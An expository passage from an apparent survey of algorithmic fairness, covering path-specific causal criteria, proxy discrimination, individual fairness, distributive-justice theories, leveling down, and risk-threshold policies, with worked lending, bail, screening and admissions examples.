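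New applicants also pose a problem, because their data come from the real world rather than the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's recorded value for any feature whose distribution differs between the two worlds, and average over the feature's possible values. In the construction example, the agency would predict from an applicant's sex and background, without the result of their strength test. A strong woman would get no credit for her result, even though the route through strength was the one everyone had agreed to allow. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) addresses this problem, and Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive exact formulas for the most accurate predictions that respect such limits.

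### Splitting a disparity into parts

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) connect the choice of routes to two American legal doctrines. They associate the direct effect with disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group. An employer or lender may defend such a rule as a business necessity, for instance because it tests something the job requires.

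A disparity can also arise without the trait causing it. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* writes the gap between two groups' average results as the sum of a direct part, an indirect part that runs through mediators, and a spurious part. The spurious part comes from earlier circumstances that are correlated with the trait but not caused by it. To calculate the parts, one starts with one group and changes one thing at a time until it matches the other.

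Take loans, with A = 1 for white and 0 for Black borrowers. Let Z be parents' savings, which average $50,000 for white and $20,000 for Black borrowers, and let W be the borrower's income. With both in thousands of dollars, suppose that

W = 20 + 10A + 0.5Z and Y = 50 + 3A + 0.4W + 0.2Z,

where Y is the percentage of the loan repaid. The direct 3 points might arise because loan officers give white borrowers more time when they fall behind.

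| Change, starting with Black borrowers | Average percentage repaid | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | |
| Loan officers treat them as white | 69 | Direct: 3 |
| They also earn what they would have earned if white | 73 | Indirect: 4 |
| Their parents also have white parents' average savings | 85 | Spurious: 12 |

The business necessity set contains the parts of the gap that a predictor may reflect. Plečko and Bareinboim require every part outside the set to be zero in the predictions. Every part inside it must be as large in the predictions as in the actual outcome. The lender in the example could therefore face any of these requirements, among others:

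| Business necessity set | Required gap in average predicted repayment |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 points |
| Indirect | 4 points |
| Indirect and spurious | 16 points |
| Direct, indirect and spurious | 19 points |

They connect the empty set with demographic parity and the full set with predictive parity, and propose on that basis to reconcile the two.

The rule for permitted routes constrains the size of permitted effects, whereas earlier path-specific work limited only the forbidden ones. It would rule out the construction agency's error, because if a strength test lowers women's actual ratings by 1 point, it must not lower their predicted ratings by 1.4. But the rule also forbids a lender from making the income effect smaller in its predictions than it really is. That protects accuracy, but it is hard to see whom a smaller effect would wrong. Beigang's causal relevance fairness sets only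 an upper limit.

The word "spurious" can also mislead. The borrowers' own race did not cause the 12 points, but discrimination against their parents may have. Counterfactual fairness would let the lender use the parents' savings without question, whereas this view at least requires someone to decide whether the spurious part belongs in the set.

### Judging people by a fictitious world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, reject sorting causal routes into fair and unfair ones. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally, and argue that people must make three moral choices before any algorithm can help: what makes two people equal for the task, which traits are protected, and how treatment should depend on the relevant difference. In a bail hearing, the relevant difference might be the probability of reoffending.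 If society decides that defendants should not be held responsible for the effect of their ethnicity on that probability, a court should use the probability each defendant would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world. In that world, protected traits have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, whether just or unjust.

Nobody has data from such a world, so a step called warping approximates it by adjusting real records. Suppose a Black defendant has four prior arrests, which is more than 60 percent of Black defendants of the same age have. If a white defendant with the same rank among white defendants of that age has two, warping changes the Black defendant's four to two. It then adjusts every other feature that ethnicity influences, in turn, and the outcome in the same way. The model is trained on the adjusted records, and new defendants' records are adjusted the same way.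 Each defendant keeps their rank within their own group, while the difference between the groups disappears.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals both hold in the fictitious world. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the fictitious world leaves out the group differences that caused the conflict, and courts release people into the real world, where those differences remain. Approximating the fictitious world also depends on the causal assumptions discussed above, and *Privilege Scores* (2025) acknowledges that the methods best suited to it require a causal graph.

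Bothmann and colleagues defend removing every effect of a protected trait because, they say, path-specific methods do not match what many current laws require. That is doubtful for the United States, where business necessity can justify a disparate impact. Their approach can handle the driver with poor eyesight, since society may decide not to protect eyesight for licensing. It works less well for the construction agency, which must adjust women's strength scores as well as the effect of having children if sex is protected, and removes neither effect if it is not. Under this approach, Berkeley would have to guess which department each woman would have chosen had her sex not influenced her, and judge her application accordingly.

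### Whether a ZIP code is a proxy for race

Kilbertus and colleagues let whoever draws the graph decide what counts as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what should count as one. Its example is a lender whose algorithm has no information about race but learns that ZIP code predicts repayment. Because housing is segregated, ZIP code also correlates strongly with race.

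The account based on statistical fit treats ZIP code as a proxy for race if the two are correlated strongly enough. But a correlation can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. For example, a ZIP code might be 80 percent Black and still contain only a tenth of the city's Black residents. Almost all US veterans were men in 1979, but the Supreme Court declined that year to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because non-veterans included both men and women. The account also needs a cutoff for the strength of the correlation, and it doesn't explain why using a correlated trait would be wrong.

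On the account based on information value, ZIP code is a proxy for race only if it predicts repayment solely because it correlates with race. Graduation from a women's college might meet this test for sex if an algorithm marked down the college's graduates only because few women had succeeded in the job before. ZIP code fails the test because it also reflects wealth and income, which differ among people of the same race. Many people will find that answer too lenient. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a causal version, from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, that also covers cases where race affects the outcome through something the lender has not recorded. If race affects wealth and the lender has no data on wealth, ZIP code may count as a proxy under this version, though that could change if the lender buys better data.

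ZIP code most clearly counts as a proxy for race on a historical account, because past housing discrimination helps explain why it picks out Black applicants. This seems closest to what people object to when lenders use ZIP codes. But past injustice also helps explain differences in income and savings, so a lender that had to avoid every such proxy could hardly assess anyone. The account identifies a reason for concern, but it needs a further principle to determine when that concern should prevail.

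If intention makes a proxy, whether ZIP code is a proxy for race depends on why the lender uses it. A lender that chose ZIP codes in order to turn away Black applicants used a proxy, while one whose algorithm picked up the same pattern without the lender intending it did not, even if both refused the same people. This view also raises the question of whether a university that uses ZIP codes to admit more Black students is using a proxy for race, and legal scholars disagree about the answer.

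*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistics, causes and intentions, and finds a cluster of related concerns with no single clear definition. The ZIP code example supports that conclusion. An auditor would do better to name the specific concern than to argue over whether a case counts as proxy discrimination, because each concern requires different evidence: a correlation, a comparison within races, a history of the neighborhood or the lender's internal records.

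### Who decides which routes are acceptable

Researchers can measure a route's effect if the causal graph is correct, but someone must first decide whether the route is unfair. Nabi and Shpitser use human intuition as their standard and leave the choice to people who know the setting. Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine the business necessity set. Bothmann and colleagues treat such choices as political. Intuition and consensus help least in disputed cases, and a lender allowed to define its own business necessities has an incentive to list many.

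People also use different grounds to judge whether a causal route is fair. Some appeal to relevance to the task, which justifies a strength test in construction but not in accounting. Others appeal to responsibility, since people may fairly bear the results of their own free choices but not of other people's prejudice. Others consider whether the institution itself helped create the disadvantage.

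At Berkeley these grounds support different conclusions. A committee could not ignore which department an applicant had chosen, because each department had its own places to fill. The women did choose their departments, but if schools had discouraged them from studying mathematics, it is hard to hold them fully responsible for avoiding departments that required it. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society might be guilty of creating the wrong incentives while the university did not discriminate. Yet a university also decides how many places to fund in each department. If Berkeley had given more generous funding to the departments that men preferred, its own budget decisions would have been part of the route through department, and the university could be at fault even if its admissions committees were not.

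## Criteria derived from theories of distributive justice

Judging whether a causal route is fair requires deciding what people should be held responsible for and what institutions owe them. Theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and burdens, address these questions in general terms. Several researchers have derived fairness criteria from such theories or principles.

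### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, which researchers now call individual fairness. They assume a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The algorithm M gives each person a probability of each possible decision. For every pair of people x and y, it must satisfy

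D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart their probabilities are. If the only decisions are yes and no, D can be the difference in their chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

A lender might measure the distance between applicants by credit score, with 100 points counting as a distance of 1. Applicants with scores of 640 and 660 are then 0.2 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 20 percentage points. A cutoff at 650 violates the condition, because the applicant with 660 is certain of a loan and the applicant with 640 has no chance. The lender could instead raise the chance steadily from 0 at a score of 600 to 100 percent at 700. Many rules satisfy the condition, including giving everybody the same chance, and Dwork and colleagues let the lender use whichever costs it least.

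They also prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the largest gap the condition allows between two groups' approval rates is the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group must move to make it match the other. Suppose half of the green applicants score 680 and half 660, while half of the blue applicants score 660 and half 640. Moving every blue applicant up by 20 points makes the groups match, so their approval rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

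The protection is weaker when the groups are further apart. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 100 of 1,000 people. Ninety members of the minority and 90 other people have low credit scores. A credit card company that dislikes the minority could send everyone with a low score a hostile message instead of its usual offer. This would drive away 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else while still treating similar people alike. For such cases, they suggest requiring demographic parity between the groups and keeping the Lipschitz condition only within each group. Another option is to change the distance so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, on the grounds that unequal access to resources may have left some people's potential undeveloped.

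The inequality has hardly any moral content until somebody chooses the distance, because the distance determines what fairness requires. If distance is measured by credit score, the best blue applicants (660) are 0.2 away from the best green ones (680), and the lender may treat the blue applicants somewhat worse. If it is measured by rank within each group, the distance is 0 and the lender must treat them identically. A distance of 1 between any two people of different races would even let the lender refuse everyone of one race.

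Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a distance is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. The distance may also have to take group membership into account, which is the "awareness" in their title. In their example, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in another. An employer that ignores culture and hires from finance selects the less talented students from the first culture. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), on predicting when an event will happen, still leaves people to define similarity for each context, and warns that their different judgments may introduce bias.

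### What political philosophy offers

*Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (Binns, 2017) surveys theories that might guide such choices and finds that accounts of wrongful discrimination transfer poorly to algorithms. Some philosophers say discrimination is wrong because the decision-maker shows animosity or disrespect, but a scoring formula has no attitudes, although its developers may. Others say it is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, but that objection would apply to every statistical prediction. It might also apply to most human decisions, since an employer who relies on a test is generalizing from test scores to job performance.

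Binns thinks that "fairness", as computer scientists use the word, stands for a variety of egalitarian concerns. Egalitarians disagree about whether welfare, resources, people's ability to do certain things, or their standing as citizens should be equal. Most research on fair algorithms assumes that a decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it, which is often doubtful.

The right kind of equality may also depend on what an institution distributes, as the philosopher Michael Walzer argued. A test for voters would be wrong even if everyone had an equal opportunity to take it, but a test for a job may be fair. Binns suggests that equality of opportunity might suit hiring and insurance. Airport security might instead need to search every group at the same rate, even if base rates differ, because singling out one group damages social solidarity.

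Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's free choices. Apart from any concern about race, they could object to COMPAS because it considers defendants' families and neighborhoods, which people often don't choose. But a choice doesn't always justify the disadvantage that follows from it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism would not help people who gave up paid work to care for dependents. Binns adds the case of someone who stays in a high-crime neighborhood to improve it. Court records rarely show why a defendant lives where they do, so a developer who accepted luck egalitarianism might still be unable to apply it.

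### Effort and circumstance

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) expresses part of this debate in formulas. It divides a person's features into effort, which includes everything the person is morally accountable for, and circumstances, such as race or family of birth. Let d be what a person should receive on the basis of effort alone, and a what they actually receive. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage that the algorithm's errors give them. Equality of opportunity requires people who have made the same effort to have the same prospects of u, whatever their circumstances z.

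In the version they name after the philosopher John Rawls, this means

F(u | z, d) = F(u | z′, d)

for every d and any two circumstances z and z′, where F is the distribution of u. The luck-egalitarian version, which comes from the economist John Roemer, replaces d with π, the person's rank in d among people with the same circumstances. Roemer's reason is that circumstances affect how much effort people make, and nobody is responsible for the average of their group.

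Suppose years of education count as effort and sex as circumstance. Two women, Alice and Anna, have 5 and 3 years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have 7 and 5. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects. The luck-egalitarian version gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has more education than the other applicant of their sex, and may place her above Bob.

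Heidari and colleagues prove that each of the following criteria is equality of opportunity under particular assumptions about what people deserve and what they receive.

| Criterion | What a person deserves, d | What a person receives, a | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The actual outcome | The prediction | Rawlsian |
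| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for negative predictions as well as positive | The prediction | The actual outcome | Luck-egalitarian |

In the proof for equalized odds, 1 stands for repaying a loan or being predicted to repay, and 0 for defaulting or being predicted to default. Applicants who would repay deserve 1, so their u is 0 if the lender approves them and −1 if it refuses them. Equal prospects of u therefore require the same false negative rate in every group. Applicants who would default deserve 0, so their u is 1 if the lender approves them and 0 if it refuses them, which means the false positive rates must match too.

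The table shows what a supporter of each criterion has to believe. Equalized odds assumes that people are accountable for the actual outcome. If loan applicants default because prejudiced employers won't hire them, that assumption is false and this argument for equalized odds fails. Equal accuracy treats a mistake that helps someone the same as a mistake that harms them. Predictive parity assumes that people are accountable for their predicted risk, which is sometimes reasonable. For example, the law punishes equally drunk drivers alike whether or not they crash. Heidari and colleagues also describe an online course in which a program predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an oral exam, and those who fail must wait a year to retake it. Students care about passing and are responsible for how they studied, so a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every race.

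The label "luck-egalitarian" fits predictive parity less well than the proof suggests. In the lending example at the start, the algorithm predicted repayment for 10 of 15 green applicants and 5 of 15 blue ones, so the middle-ranked green applicant has a positive prediction and the middle-ranked blue applicant has a negative one. Roemer would count these two as having made the same effort, but the proof treats everyone with the same prediction as having the same rank. This removes the adjustment for circumstances that distinguished Roemer's view from the Rawlsian one.

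Other conceptions of equal opportunity demand less. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that positions be open to everyone with the relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues interpret this as leaving the protected trait out of the algorithm's inputs. A libertarian conception would let a lender use any algorithm it liked, including one that considers race. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) also classifies criteria by the conception of equal opportunity behind them, and finds that computer scientists often misunderstand the philosophy they borrow.

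Heidari and colleagues leave the division between effort and circumstance to experts and the people affected, while Roemer would have each society decide it democratically. The formulas cannot determine that division, but they show which moral claim a lender would have to defend.

### Fair equality of chances

Some of the same researchers later proposed a more general principle, fair equality of chances. It requires that

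E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

for any two socially important groups g and g′ and every value j. Here U is the benefit or harm a person receives, E is its average, and j is the value of J, which stands for whatever justifies giving some people more than others. Depending on the case, J could be need, responsibility or merit. The principle allows some luck. An imperfect procedure may favor people born on even dates over equally deserving people born on odd ones, but it may not favor one race over another. The researchers present it as a necessary condition for a fair procedure, not a sufficient one.

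The principle becomes equalized odds if the decision is the benefit and the actual outcome justifies it. The school program that gives cash to likely dropouts fits this description, since being about to drop out is the reason to receive the cash. But if more Black pupils than white pupils would drop out, then under equalized odds the white pupils who get cash will on average need it less than the Black pupils who do. The researchers accept this because every available criterion has some counterintuitive result.

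When the two roles are reversed, the principle becomes predictive parity for both kinds of prediction. In their example, a company lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and uses ten hours of practice to predict who would have a fatal crash. The benefit is survival, and they assume that drivers whom the company advises to race have a claim to it, while those who race against its advice have no comparable claim. Among drivers who got the same advice, the same share of every group must then survive. They admit that they chose this view of what drivers deserve in order to illustrate the criterion.

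Neither criterion follows if the value of a decision differs between groups. Suppose that reliable blue applicants have no savings and gain twice as much from a loan as reliable green applicants. If the lender approves 80 percent of reliable green applicants, equal average benefit would require it to approve only 40 percent of reliable blue ones. Counting the loan itself as the benefit, instead of what it does for the borrower, avoids this absurd result, but it requires taking a position on what should be equal, which is one of the questions Binns raised.

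Fair equality of chances compares group averages, so it doesn't guarantee any individual an equal chance. The philosopher Sune Holm has defended criteria such as equalized odds as applications of John Broome's principle of fairness, under which people with equally strong claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it if they cannot all have equal amounts. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that Broome's principle concerns the chances of actual individuals. If a lender used a fixed rule that was certain to accept half of the reliable applicants in each group and certain to refuse the other half, the groups' approval rates would match, but none of those applicants would have had a 50 percent chance of approval.

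### Three rankings of three lending policies

Theories of justice also disagree about whether equality is the right aim. Suppose a lender has 100 reliable green applicants and 100 reliable blue ones, and the blue applicants are poorer. It could rely on credit files, which favor the green applicants. It could also check rent records, which would help blue applicants but take so much staff time that the lender would make fewer loans. Or it could use a written test that most reliable applicants in both groups would fail.

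| Policy | Reliable green applicants approved | Reliable blue applicants approved | Gap | Total, counting blue approvals double | Groups with at least 50 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit files | 95 | 45 | 50 | 185 | 1 |
| Files and rent records | 60 | 50 | 10 | 160 | 2 |
| Written test | 40 | 40 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

A strict egalitarian, who cares only about the gap, prefers the written test, then the rent records, then the credit files. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. If a loan to a blue applicant counts double, the credit files come first and the written test last. A sufficientarian wants everyone to reach a minimum. If the minimum is approval for half of the reliable applicants in each group, the rent records come first, then the credit files, then the written test.

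These rankings depend on numbers that the theories don't specify. A prioritarian who gave each blue approval more than seven times the weight of a green one would prefer the rent records to the credit files. With a minimum of 40 instead of 50, all three policies would satisfy the sufficientarian.

### Leveling down

The written test gives both groups fewer loans than either alternative does, yet the strict egalitarian ranks it first. This ranking illustrates the leveling-down objection to strict egalitarianism, which is that if only equality matters, taking something from the better off is an improvement even when nobody gains.

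*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that methods for enforcing equality between groups often achieve it by making the better-off group worse off. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 60 of 100 cases among Black patients and 80 of 100 among white patients. A hospital might raise the figure for Black patients to 70 by labeling more doubtful cases as high risk, though this would lead to some unnecessary scans. If raising it further would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital could still equalize the rates by relabeling some white patients as low risk. The system would then miss ten more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

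This happens because the criterion requires equal rates but doesn't set their level. Software usually searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the decisions about which the model is least certain reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain such cases. The software therefore tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues observed this in two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Using Fairlearn on census records of American adults, they enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's fell. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

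Mittelstadt and colleagues recognize that a fall in one group's rate isn't necessarily leveling down, because it may be needed to help the other group. An employer with ten vacancies cannot hire more women without hiring fewer men. To test whether the losses were avoidable, they replaced equality with minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach a set level. On the same census records, the share of women predicted positive rose to match the men's, which did not fall. Reaching full parity this way reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, but raising the women's rate only to its level under ordinary parity, without lowering the men's, reduced accuracy less.

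These experiments show that the losses were avoidable for predictions that are not in limited supply, but not that a higher rate is always a benefit. Catching more cancers helps patients, but approving more loan applicants also means approving more people who will default, so a minimum for lending would be better applied to the approval rate among reliable applicants.

Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can reply that leveling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Others allow any inequality that benefits the worst-off group. Heidari and colleagues tested such a rule on data about crime in 1,994 American communities, maximizing the average benefit of the worse-off group while limiting prediction error. An error-equalizing method quickly closed the gaps between the groups but left the worse-off group with far less benefit. The comparison favors their rule by design, because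 they invented the benefit formulas and their rule maximizes the quantity they compared.

Leveling down may serve a further purpose. Benton County, Oregon, once suspended all marriage licenses during a dispute over same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Both governments took something away from everyone, but only Jackson's decision expressed contempt for a group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might similarly hold back a model's performance for one group to press a company to improve it for another. They add that developers rarely consider such reasons, and that fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell who was made worse off.

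Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, compare such criteria to ideal theory in political philosophy, which describes how a just world would work. In a just world, cancer screening might work equally well for everyone because everyone had good health care. A hospital that makes screening equal by missing more cancers in white patients does so without providing the health care that would have produced that equality in a just world.

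### Making the trade-offs explicit

Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising Trade-offs Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, propose that organizations stop looking for a single correct metric. They argue that fairness is closely connected to welfare and autonomy, and that the acceptable balance among the three depends on the context. They suggest that decision-makers choose "key ethics indicators" that reflect their values in each case, and compare algorithms on all of them.

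This would prevent the worst mistakes in the examples above. A hospital that reported the number of cancers caught in each group, as well as the gap between groups, could not present leveling down as a pure gain. The method also works for people who disagree about the underlying theory, since an egalitarian and a prioritarian can use the same table.

But a list of indicators doesn't determine how much each should count, and an organization that chooses its own indicators can leave out the embarrassing ones. The proposal also compares algorithms using the decision-maker's values, although the people who bear the consequences may have different values. Some complaints can't be answered by pointing to a trade-off. For example, an applicant whom the lender refused because of race would be unlikely to accept a higher overall approval rate as a justification.

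The proposal is most useful for choices such as whether to use the credit files or the rent records. Switching to the rent records gives reliable blue applicants five more loans and reliable green applicants 35 fewer. A lender that published those figures would have to explain why one loan to a blue applicant was, or was not, worth seven to green applicants.

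## The view that decisions should be judged by their consequences

A lender judges its policies by their consequences when it compares credit files with rent records by counting the loans each would produce. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) think designers of algorithms should always work this way, by estimating what each available policy would do to people, deciding how to weigh those effects, and choosing the policy that does best. They reject equal error rates, demographic parity and the causal criteria as design rules because enforcing them often makes people in every group worse off. They mention a 2019 Idaho bill, never passed, that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates.

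### The threshold rule

Suppose an intervention brings a benefit b if the person's outcome is positive and a cost c if it is negative, both compared with doing nothing. If the person's risk is r, intervening gains rb − (1 − r)c on average. This is more than zero when

r > c/(b + c),

so the decision-maker should intervene above that threshold. Long's formula for detention is the same, with the harm of a mistaken release in place of b.

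A blood test for diabetes takes some of the patient's money and time and causes some discomfort. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times as large as this burden, a test that finds diabetes has a net benefit of 50 − 1 = 49, and a test that finds nothing has a net loss of 1. Testing is therefore worthwhile on average when the patient's probability of diabetes is above a threshold of 1/(49 + 1), or 2 percent.

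If b and c are the same for everyone and the risk estimates are correct, a single threshold gives each person the decision with the best expected result. But Corbett-Davies and Goel, in the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe cases where one threshold may not be best. Like Long, they allow that a higher threshold for Black defendants could be justified if detaining them does more harm. A cautious decision-maker might prefer a smaller but more certain benefit. A lender without enough money for all its qualified applicants might give some groups priority. The value of one decision may also depend on the others. The argument therefore allows different thresholds, but only if the reason is a difference in costs or benefits and not a wish to make two rates match.

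### What separate thresholds cost

The 2023 version applies the rule to diabetes screening, using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults. The risk estimates depend on age, body mass index and race. At a risk threshold of 1.5 percent, doctors would screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. They could screen 75 percent of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 percent for white Americans.

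The table shows the effect on 10,000 people in each group, assuming that those affected have risks halfway between the old and new thresholds. A threshold of 1.5 percent implies that treating one person early is worth about 67 tests.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Screened with one threshold | 8,100 | 6,900 |
| Screened with separate thresholds | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| People affected | 600 lose the test | 600 gain the test |
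| Diabetes cases among them | about 11 | about 7.5 |
| Net loss, counting the cost of a test as 1 | 11 × 67 − 600 = about 140 | 600 − 7.5 × 67 = about 100 |

Neither group gains, because the Asian Americans who lose the test were at high enough risk to justify it and the white Americans who gain it were not. The loss is modest, equivalent to 240 tests among 20,000 people, because everyone affected was already close to the threshold. It would grow quickly if the groups differed more and the thresholds had to move further.

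This conflict is another instance of the problem of infra-marginality, and it extends beyond diabetes. For almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the highest expected benefit violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

Similar reasoning counts against removing race or sex from a risk score. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If doctors used a score that left out race, a nominal threshold of 1.5 percent would correspond to an actual risk of about 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. In Broward County, about 55 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men, so judges who treat women and men with the same score alike hold women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that scores based on race may encourage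 false beliefs about inherent differences, and that the benefits of leaving race out may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks.

Screening is an unusually favorable example for the argument. The same patient bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit of treatment, so each patient has a reason to want the best threshold. A defendant would usually rather go free, whatever their level of risk. The 2018 version of the argument includes the reply that most violent offenders know their victims, so the benefits of detention mostly go to the defendant's own community. That may be true, but those benefits still go to people other than the detained defendant.

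### The estimates for Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much worse the outcomes of bail decisions would be if the decisions had to satisfy parity. They scored a policy by the violent crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains, where c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Without any fairness requirement, the best policy detains everyone whose risk is above c. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best policy still uses risk thresholds, but they generally differ by race.

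The proof for false positive rates works by swapping defendants within a group. Suppose a court detains 20 people with a risk of 10 percent and releases 45 people with a risk of 60 percent. Each set contains 18 people who would not commit a violent crime. Detaining the second set instead of the first therefore leaves the false positive rate unchanged, but prevents 27 crimes instead of 2. The court also detains 25 more people, but the swap is still a net gain under the formula, which gives a detention less weight than a crime. A court can keep making such improvements until it detains everyone above some threshold in each group and nobody below it.

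The researchers then used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, counting an arrest for a violent crime within two years as reoffending. Their own risk model, which did not use race, predicted slightly better than COMPAS. For each criterion, they found the thresholds that met it and prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants. They fitted the model and thresholds on 70 percent of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 random splits.

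| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the court would have released the person if it had considered only public safety. The increase is relative, so if released defendants would otherwise commit 100 violent crimes, demographic parity would raise the number to 109.

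The single threshold also detains people who would not commit a violent crime: 32 percent of the Black defendants in that group and 14 percent of the white ones. Overall, it detains 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Demographic parity would bring both overall rates to 30 percent, so for every 100 defendants of each race, the court would detain 10 fewer Black people and 12 more white people. The additional white detainees are the low-risk people in the table.

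These estimates are good evidence that the conflict is large enough to matter, but they depend on detaining exactly 30 percent of defendants. They would be different for a county that detained fewer people or supervised them at home. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that bias in arrest data is a smaller problem for violent crime, where the racial distribution of arrests roughly matches what victims report. They add that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to race-specific thresholds.

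A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores it is applied to. The lender without rent records put blue applicants at a disadvantage by ignoring useful information about them, although its scores were calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a malicious official could ignore information in the same way to favor a group. If the average risk of white defendants is below the threshold, giving each of them that average as a score would keep them all out of jail.

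### Criteria that everyone would vote against

College admissions are harder to judge by results, because people disagree about how to balance academic success against diversity. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that many formal criteria lead to policies that all sides would reject. This is an objection to the argument that formal criteria are useful as neutral rules when people disagree.

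They consider two families of causal criteria. The first limits how decisions affect disparities, given what would happen to people under each decision:

- Counterfactual equalized odds requires that among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of every race. The same must hold among those who would not graduate.
- Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates among applicants who are alike in what would happen to them if admitted and if rejected, and possibly in some other chosen features.
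- Counterfactual predictive parity requires that among rejected applicants, the same share of every race would have graduated if admitted.

The second family limits the effect of the protected trait on decisions, and contains counterfactual fairness and the path-specific criteria.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could afford another policy that every decision-maker in some set prefers. Here, each member of the admissions committee gives every applicant a value, such as

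u(x) = P(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0),

and wants the highest total value among those admitted. Members may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it isn't negative. The theorem also covers other values, provided that the members agree on which applicants have positive value and on how to rank applicants within each group.

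Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places. Strong applicants have an 80 percent chance of graduating and weak ones 40 percent. The majority has 400 strong and 200 weak applicants, and the target group has 100 strong and 300 weak. A lottery meets every criterion in the two families except counterfactual predictive parity, which it generally fails.

| Policy | Target-group students admitted | Expected graduates |
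|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 200 | 300 |
| All 100 strong and 110 weak target-group applicants, and 290 strong majority applicants | 210 | 356 |
| Strong applicants only | 100 | 400 |

The second policy gives more diversity and more graduates than the lottery, so every member of the committee prefers it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that meets counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or a path-specific criterion is strongly dominated. "Almost every" here means, roughly, that a distribution drawn at random has no chance of being an exception. The theorem also requires applicants' values to vary smoothly, without large numbers of people tied at the same value.

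This is because any policy that isn't dominated admits people above a cutoff in each group, so with two groups the committee has only two cutoffs to choose. Filling all the places and admitting future graduates at equal rates in both groups together determine both cutoffs. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal admission rates among those who would not graduate, which those cutoffs could satisfy only by coincidence.

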